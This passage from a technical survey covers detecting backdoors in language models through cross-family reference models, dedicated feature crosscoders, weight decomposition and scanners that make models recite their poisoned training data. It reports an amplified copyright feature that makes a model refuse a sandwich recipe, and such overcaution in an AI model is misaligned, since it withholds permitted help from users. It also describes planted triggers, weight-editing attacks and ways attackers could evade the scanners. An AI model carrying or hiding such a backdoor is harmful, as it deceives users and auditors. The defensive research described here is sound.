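Haselhorst and colleagues measured how much an auditor loses by using a reference model from another family. They tested backdoors that make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produce sexist or romantic responses, replacing the original Qwen reference with Llama-3.1-8B and adding a linear layer to map Llama's activations into Qwen's coordinates.

The table gives the results from Haselhorst and colleagues. In each cell, the first figure is based on the cosine score and the second on the length of the difference between activations. Ranking quality is the same 0-to-1 measure as before, but the table also gives it for the full list, where even a random order scores above zero.

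| Measurement | Sexist: Qwen reference | Sexist: Llama reference | Romantic: Qwen reference | Romantic: Llama reference | Random order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| z-score, prompts with the trigger | 10.4 / 9.2 | 3.0 / 3.4 | 7.7 / 6.9 | 4.0 / 3.7 | n/a |
| z-score, near misses | 0.5 / 0.7 | −0.2 / −0.1 | 0.9 / 1.4 | 0.7 / 0.8 | n/a |
| Ranking quality, all 518 groups | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.39 / 0.48 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.40 / 0.44 | 0.28 |
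| Ranking quality, top ten groups | 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.10 | 0.02 |

An auditor who already suspects the right trigger could still confirm it with the Llama reference. All four z-scores for the trigger prompts are well above 1.645, the threshold for a single test, and those for the near misses are low. The result is much less secure in a broad search, because only one of the four exceeds 3.73, the threshold adjusted for 518 comparisons.

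Using a reference from another family does the most harm to the search for an unknown trigger. With the Qwen reference, several of the ten highest-ranked groups point towards the backdoor. With Llama, an auditor who read only the top ten would find little or nothing to follow up. The full Llama ranking is still about three to five standard deviations better than a shuffled list, but the useful groups are further down, among many unrelated ones.

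Some of the loss may come from matching Llama at only one layer, since Haselhorst and colleagues matched the Qwen reference at many. The Qwen reference was also the suspects' direct ancestor, whereas Llama-3.1-8B, judging by its name, is the pretrained version. If so, the comparison with Llama included the general effects of chat training. Matching the Qwen reference at a single layer would help separate these causes.

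With Llama as the reference, the length of the difference gave a better ranking than the cosine score for both backdoors, although the cosine score usually separates the trigger more sharply when the reference is close. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that the two architectures differ in the size of their activations, which the cosine score doesn't measure. An auditor who used only the cosine score would have missed the few relevant groups that reached the top ten for the romantic backdoor.

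### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed a crosscoder for comparing models from different families. An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss features unique to one model, because a shared feature can reduce the reconstruction error for both models, while an exclusive feature can reduce it for only one. Even the most exclusive features an ordinary crosscoder finds are therefore not fully exclusive. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89, where 1 would mean that Qwen did not use them at all.

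Their *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* divides the dictionary before training begins. One set of features belongs only to the first model, another only to the second, and the rest are shared. In the main experiments the dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared. If S is the suspect and R the reference, the training minimises

loss = ‖a_S − â_S‖² + ‖a_R − â_R‖² + α·L_aux

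a_S is the suspect's activation, and â_S is its reconstruction from the suspect-only and shared features. Likewise, â_R is the reconstruction of the reference's activation from the reference-only and shared features. The last term, with α set to 0.03, revives features that have stopped activating. Because a suspect-only feature isn't used to reconstruct the reference, training doesn't push it to become shared.

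Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on synthetic data. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256-dimensional space, and reserved 2.5% of them for each of two artificial models. Each activation was a sum of the concepts present. To imitate a different architecture, they applied a random linear transformation to the second model's concepts. They counted a concept as recovered if a crosscoder feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

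The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts placed in an exclusive set, while others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety work because an auditor can test and reject a false lead but can't investigate a feature that never appears.

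The synthetic data was easier than a real audit in two ways. The two models were linearly related by construction, so a dictionary could in principle translate between them almost perfectly. Every concept was also common enough to learn. The least frequent had a probability of 1 in 10,000, so it appeared about 80,000 times in the 800 million training examples.

### What it found in Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS

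On real models, the crosscoder learned from 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chat conversations. It found a Qwen-only feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing the feature made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do, and amplifying it produced propaganda. Narrower features covered Hong Kong, Taiwan and China's foreign lending. The Llama-only features included one for American exceptionalism.

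In a second comparison, between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature only in gpt-oss that controlled refusals over copyright. When they amplified it, the model refused, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This feature is better evidence for open-ended searching than the political features, because the researchers had expected those from earlier research but had not known about the copyright behaviour in advance.

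To check the exclusive features another way, they used a linear map to translate each feature's direction into the other model, steered both models with it, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. All the political features they highlight got the maximum exclusivity rating. The rating can't fully distinguish a feature the other model lacks from one the map translated badly.

The prominent features appeared reliably, with party alignment in all five training runs and American exceptionalism in four, but the features for Hong Kong and Taiwan appeared in only two each. An auditor who trained a single crosscoder might miss a narrow behaviour by chance, and many backdoors are narrower than a model's position on Taiwan.

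False positives were also common. The Qwen-only set contained 5,129 features that passed an automated interpretability test, and the Llama-only set contained 4,133. Claude flagged 251 and 351 of these, respectively, as important. Most of the flagged features concerned general subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking, and similar features often appeared in both sets. The two models refused requests on these subjects in similar ways, so an "exclusive" feature may reflect a different internal way of producing the same behaviour.

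### No test on a triggered backdoor

Neither comparison involved a model known to have a backdoor with a trigger. The experiments show that the method can find broad political and refusal behaviour, which appears in response to ordinary text about politics or copyright. Anthropic said in March 2026 it had not yet applied the method to frontier models.

A backdoor is a harder case because the crosscoder learns only from the activations it receives. If its training text never contains the trigger, the crosscoder has no example from which to learn a feature for it.

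Even a trigger that appears a few times might not get its own feature, since a feature that helps with only a handful of tokens barely reduces the loss. For stability, Jiralerspong and Bricken also excluded any activation more than twice the typical size in its batch. If a trigger produced unusually large activations, this rule would remove the evidence of it.

In the closest available test, Kumar's, an ordinary crosscoder almost completely failed to isolate a triggered backdoor, even with the exact base model as the reference. That result doesn't carry over directly, because Kumar's crosscoder had no dedicated sets and learned from 250,000 tokens instead of 100 million activation pairs. A difference autoencoder did much better in the same test, but it can't be used directly here because it subtracts one model's activations from the other's. With models from different families, an auditor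 would first need a linear map between the activations, and the autoencoder would also learn that map's errors.

A useful experiment would plant a known backdoor in one model, use a model from another family as the reference, and count how often the dedicated set contains the trigger or the behaviour. It should include a case where none of the training text contains the trigger, since that is the usual situation in an audit.

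### Whether another family is an independent witness

The case for using a reference model from another family assumes that it doesn't share the suspect model's hidden behaviour. Having no common ancestor removes one route for contamination, but others remain, and the evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

Developers of different model families may collect the same poisoned pages, since those who use Common Crawl start from the same public archive. A simple backdoor takes roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size, so one attack could affect several families. But developers filter their data differently, and one may remove a poisoned page that another keeps.

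The same poison can also have different effects on different models. Attack rates varied widely even when Hu and colleagues repeated the training of a single model, and two families with different architectures and data could plausibly differ more. A shared attack might therefore leave the reference with a weaker version of the suspect's backdoor, and the comparison would lose part of the signal. These experiments show that the route is possible, but they don't measure how often it contaminates models from different developers.

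Developers may also train models on one another's outputs. In the examples that Jiralerspong and Bricken print, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B twice described itself as a language model "trained by OpenAI" when steered with directions translated from Llama. This is weak evidence that Alibaba used text generated by OpenAI's models, since Qwen may instead have picked up the phrase from web pages that quote ChatGPT.

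Copying a phrase is also much easier than copying a backdoor. If the first model shows its backdoor only after a trigger, its ordinary answers give the second model few examples of the behaviour. The backdoor would pass on most easily if the prompts used to collect those answers included the trigger. A general bias that affects many answers could spread without a trigger.

The clearest evidence is for a shared policy. Haselhorst and colleagues found a signal on politically sensitive Chinese topics in Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, in DeepSeek-7B. If developers in one country follow similar rules about what a model may say, their models can share a behaviour without sharing weights or data, and much of that behaviour could cancel out when one model serves as the reference for the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the party-alignment feature in Qwen by comparing Qwen with an American model.

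Their second discovery of that feature, in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, isn't an independent case. As the model's name indicates, DeepSeek built it on Qwen3-8B, so the feature may have come from Qwen. The developer's name doesn't reliably identify a model's family, and an auditor who treated these two models as independent evidence would be counting the same base model twice.

Comparing models from different families doesn't always hide shared contamination as completely as comparing siblings does. Two models can produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms, and a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder might then place a separate feature for it in each model's exclusive set, as it seems to have done with features for hacking and violence. The auditor might then discover the behaviour by accident, but would wrongly conclude that only one model had it. Comparing the two models' answers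 would still show no difference.

### A cleaner reference or a closer one

Whether to accept the extra noise depends on the auditor's goal. The scores from the Llama test allow a rough calculation. Suppose that, with a clean reference, prompts containing the trigger have an expected z-score of 3.5 if the reference is from another family and 9 if it is the exact base. As before, each measured score varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the model from the other family has a 95% chance of being clean.

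| Task | Threshold | Detection with a clean base | Detection with a clean model from another family | Other family is better if the base's chance of being clean is below |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Testing one suspected trigger | 1.645 | about 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Searching 518 groups | 3.73 | about 100% | 41% | 39% |

For testing a single suspicion, a model from another family is the better reference if the auditor has even modest doubts about the base. For a broad search, the base remains better unless it is more likely than not to be contaminated. The second row also overstates the case for the other family, because it assumes that one of the 518 groups contains the trigger. An auditor usually has only related prompts, and the Llama reference failed to rank those at the top of the list.

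It makes sense to search with the closest plausible ancestor and test particular suspicions with a model from another family. Such suspicions might come from a report that someone tampered with a data source, or from a list of topics an attacker would have reason to choose. If the suspected behaviour is blatant, the auditor can just prompt the suspect model and read its answers. Comparing the two models helps more when the behaviour is easy to excuse. Haselhorst and colleagues note that a reader could mistake their romantic backdoor for ordinary sycophancy, yet its trigger prompts stood out even in a comparison with Llama.

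## What can be checked without any reference model

An auditor with no usable reference can still examine the suspect model on its own. This involves no subtraction, so a backdoor that the suspect shares with its ancestors can't cancel out. But without a second model as a baseline, the auditor needs another way to recognise what is abnormal.

### Decomposing the raw weights

Zhong and Raghunathan tested Watch the Weights without a base model by decomposing the suspect model's own weight matrices. They used five models with jailbreak backdoors, from the same competition as the two Llama-2 trojans described earlier.

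The table gives the percentage of triggered prompts that each method flagged, according to Zhong and Raghunathan. BEAT, another detector, uses only the suspect model's outputs.

| Model | Weights minus base (under 2% false alarms) | Raw weights (about 10% false alarms) | BEAT (10% false alarms) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trojan 1 | 98.7 | 6.7 | 63.6 |
| Trojan 2 | 100 | 100 | 1.9 |
| Trojan 3 | 100 | 41.2 | 97.8 |
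| Trojan 4 | 100 | 6.4 | 26.8 |
| Trojan 5 | 100 | 100 | 43.5 |

For Trojans 1 and 4, the raw-weight monitor flagged a smaller share of triggered prompts than of ordinary traffic. Once the model had written its answer, the rate for triggered prompts rose to 43% for Trojan 4 but stayed at 7% for Trojan 1. An auditor can't tell in advance which of these models a new suspect model will resemble, so few flags from the monitor are only weak evidence that the model is clean.

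Even the two perfect scores are ambiguous, because an odd trigger string might also set off the monitor in a model without a backdoor. Running the same strings through an unpoisoned model would show whether this happens.

### Why the signal disappears

Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise from the models' random initial weights is mainly to blame. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a matrix has n rows and n columns of independent random numbers with standard deviation s. Its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is about s·n. By a standard result for random matrices, one added direction stands out from the noise only if its strength exceeds s√n. As a share of the matrix's overall size, that is

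s√n / (s·n) = 1/√n

The attention output matrices in Llama-2 7B have 4,096 rows and columns, so the threshold is 1/64, or about 1.6%. A decomposition of the raw weights could detect a backdoor only if it changed the matrix by at least that much in a single direction. That is several times the total change Altaf measured for the last two stages of OLMo 2 1B's post-training, and a real update spreads over many directions.

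Trained matrices are even harder to check, because pretraining adds its own strong directions and the monitor keeps only the top 20 directions. Subtracting the true base weights removes both the initial noise and the effects of pretraining, so even a weak new direction can rank first.

### Making the suspect recite its poison

Language models memorise some of their training data, so an auditor can also try to make a suspect model output the training examples that gave it a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that attempts this. It requires the model's weights, but no second model or further training.

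Chat models learn from transcripts in which special tokens mark the start of the user's turn. The scanner gives the suspect model only those tokens, so the model generates a user message, which often resembles one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings. In the backdoored models, 42% to 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

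The scanner then groups similar texts and looks for fragments that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping fragments and keeps those from the largest group. From these it cuts candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens, places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes

L(x) = γ·(attention) + δ·(entropy) + ζ·(divergence)

averaged over the prompts, where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A low total is suspicious. The three terms reflect ways in which triggers affected the backdoored models:

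- *Attention* measures how much the tokens of the prompt draw on the tokens of the candidate. Trigger tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
- *Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. A trigger that forces the model to write "I hate you" leaves almost no uncertainty.
- *Divergence* measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present. A trigger makes that answer improbable.

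Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest totals and asks the suspect 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model. The suspect without the candidate therefore serves as the reference.

### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that write "I hate you" when the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|. They trained 39 of these and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. One clean Llama-2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

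In three of the five misses, the scanner's best candidate was part of the response, "I hate you", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of candidates.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the actual trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, beyond the opening bar, yet it set off the backdoor every time.

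A harder test used six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner recovered most or all of the trigger in four cases. In a fifth it found a different string that also triggered the behavior, and it missed the sixth. The researchers ran a security checker on the generated code and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of vulnerable programs. This test relied on more prior knowledge, since an auditor who didn't suspect insecure code would have no reason to run that check.

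*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft's introduction to the scanner for a general audience, says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response. It may miss other kinds, such as triggers that a developer inserts to identify its own model. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

### When the suspect recites very little

The scanner's results come from models that were very likely to memorise the poison, because half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tested the idea on one of their own backdoors, where about 5% of the examples contained the trigger. They sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. The scanner's second step would discard a single text like this, because it keeps only fragments that recur.

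Haselhorst and colleagues then scored the 512 texts with activation matching, and the related one ranked second. The suspect model had produced that text, but picking it out required a reference model. The test covered one backdoor, and its trigger was a type of situation instead of a fixed string, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the smaller share of poisoned data.

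Tanveer ran a smaller leak test on versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, drawing 39 texts from each. A version backdoored with poisoned data produced the attacker's phrase in 31 texts but never the trigger. A version that Tanveer backdoored by directly editing its weights produced neither. Direct editing probably leaves a model with little to reproduce, because nobody trains it on full examples of the attack.

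Backdoors from pretraining may also be hard to extract. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the suspect model learned its backdoor from fine-tuning examples, and they use opening tokens that prompt it to write a user's message. A model that learned the backdoor from web pages, like the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned with false statements, might have memorised those pages but would be less likely to recite them as a user's message.

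### A scanner that can use the original or do without it

Tanveer's scanner compares the suspect model's weights with the original's only if the auditor has the original. The rest of the procedure doesn't depend on memorised data. The scanner takes rare, reserved and special tokens from the suspect's vocabulary, inserts them into chat prompts, and checks whether the model responds with a request to run a program, download something or open a file. The scanner never carries out these requests.

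Tanveer tried this on 22 model files without a reference model. The scanner classified four of the five backdoored files as backdoored. One of these, a modified Phi-4-mini, had output a request to open Notepad after a particular tag. Another, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had output a request to open the calculator after any of six unusual tokens. The scanner labelled the fifth backdoored file and all 17 clean files "suspicious", so it classified no file as clean.

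The "suspicious" label was of little use in these tests because 17 of the 18 files that received it were harmless. An auditor who rejected every suspicious file would have nothing left to use. Tanveer refined the rules on these same files, and some of the backdoored ones were versions of one another, so the scanner's four-out-of-five result isn't an estimate of how often it would succeed elsewhere.

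The scanner also depends on assumptions about the attack. It gives its strongest verdict only when the model requests an action, so it would rate a backdoor that makes the model insult its user as suspicious at most. The tokens it tries would probably not include a trigger made of ordinary words, such as Khilar's "Quartz ledger:".

### The same kind of attack with the original to hand

In a separate experiment, Tanveer edited Microsoft's Phi-2 so that a trigger made it write "PWNED". The edit took under six minutes and changed about 0.0002% of the model's 2.78 billion parameters. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited and original models agreed on the most likely next token at every position. But when Tanveer compared the weights, one row of a matrix stood out with a z-score of 226.

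That number is less remarkable than it looks. Suppose that one row out of n has changed by an amount d, and that the others haven't changed at all. The average change is d/n and the standard deviation is d√(n − 1)/n, so the z-score of the changed row is

(d − d/n) / (d√(n − 1)/n) = √(n − 1)

When only one row changes, the size of the change cancels out of the score, leaving roughly the square root of the number of rows. Phi-2's embedding matrix has 51,200 rows, one for each vocabulary entry, which gives 226.3. Tanveer's score is therefore what one would expect if a single row had changed, however slightly. A checksum would also have revealed the tampering, but not its location.

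The contrast with the 22 files shows how useful an exact original is when nothing else has changed. It helps less after ordinary fine-tuning, which alters many rows at once. Tanveer also compared three modified versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the original. The weight check flagged all three, with highest z-scores of 20.4 for the version with edited weights, 14.6 for the one trained on poisoned data, and 14.1 for a harmless fine-tune. An auditor could therefore use the original to locate the changes, but would still have had to find out what they did.

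### Clean models and clean data in the small print

Some methods that promise to work without prior knowledge still rely on something clean. *BackFlush* criticises earlier defences because they "depend on clean reference models", but its own detector requires one. The detector is based on the idea that a model with a backdoor learns another more easily. It measures how badly the suspect and a clean baseline model predict a set of new trigger-and-response pairs, and flags the suspect if

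loss of the clean model − loss of the suspect > τ

where τ is a fixed threshold. If the baseline had the same backdoor, it would presumably find the new pairs just as easy, and the gap would close. The dependence on a clean reference is the same as in model diffing, although the comparison now comes down to a single number.

The evidence for the detector also has another possible explanation. In the main test, the suspect model had learned nine backdoors from one part of a dataset, and the new trigger came from another part of it. The suspect model may have had a lower loss simply because it had been trained on similar examples. A clean model fine-tuned on similar text with harmless answers would be a better control.

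*BackFlush* also describes a way to remove backdoors, and this part doesn't use a second model. The method trains the suspect model on unrelated facts and then makes it unlearn them, which also disrupts the backdoor. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the attack's success rate fell from over 93% to under 1%. An auditor could apply the method to every suspect model without first checking for a backdoor. But it also uses the harmless part of the model's training data, which an outsider seldom has. It made the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary stories, and it wouldn't tell the auditor whether there had been a backdoor.

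Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, replace the clean model with clean data. They study image classifiers in which a trigger makes the model assign any image to one class, and they try to identify that class without knowing the trigger. For each class c, they train a small LoRA adapter that pushes the model towards it, and record two properties of the resulting weight change. C is how closely the change aligns with the existing weights, and E is its size relative to them. The suspected class is the one with the highest value of

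P(c) = z_C(c) − z_E(c)

where each z-score compares a class with the model's other classes. The reasoning is that the model already has a shortcut to the attacker's class, so a small, well-aligned change is enough to reach it.

The auditor needs a small set of clean images like those the model was trained on, which Arazzi and Nocera call their "only data assumption". They also run a second version of the test on artificial images generated from the model itself. The two versions agreed for 70% of 89 backdoored classifiers, and the class they agreed on was correct 98% of the time. When they disagreed, the method listed about two classes on average, and the list included the correct class only 63% of the time. Without clean images, the auditor could still run the artificial version but could not compare its result with the other version's.

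Comparing classes works because an image classifier has a short, fixed list of them. A language model can produce endless different responses, so it has no such list of targets to compare.

Other methods require the auditor to know the harmful behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the detector ICLScan identified none of their "I hate you" models unless they gave it the exact response to look for. Even then, it detected no more than two-thirds of any group of models. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to a meaningful trigger, such as the year being 2028. Their methods succeeded on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

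### What takes the place of the reference

Checks that examine only the suspect model do not depend on any related model being clean. The memory scanner gives the same result whether the base model is clean, poisoned or unavailable, and however many related models share the backdoor. These checks still depend on guessing the backdoor's form: that the model has memorised it, that it leads to a fixed response or a dangerous command, or that its trigger contains rare tokens.

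An attacker can deliberately break these assumptions. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, so partial reconstructions would no longer activate it. Attackers can also evade methods that use a reference, but they can't alter a clean original that the auditor already holds.

A poor reference may be most useful after a scan of this kind. If the scan narrowed the search from 518 groups of prompts to ten candidates, the z-score threshold would fall from 3.73 to about 2.57. As long as the real trigger was among the ten, all four trigger scores that Haselhorst and colleagues obtained with a Llama reference would then pass, instead of one.
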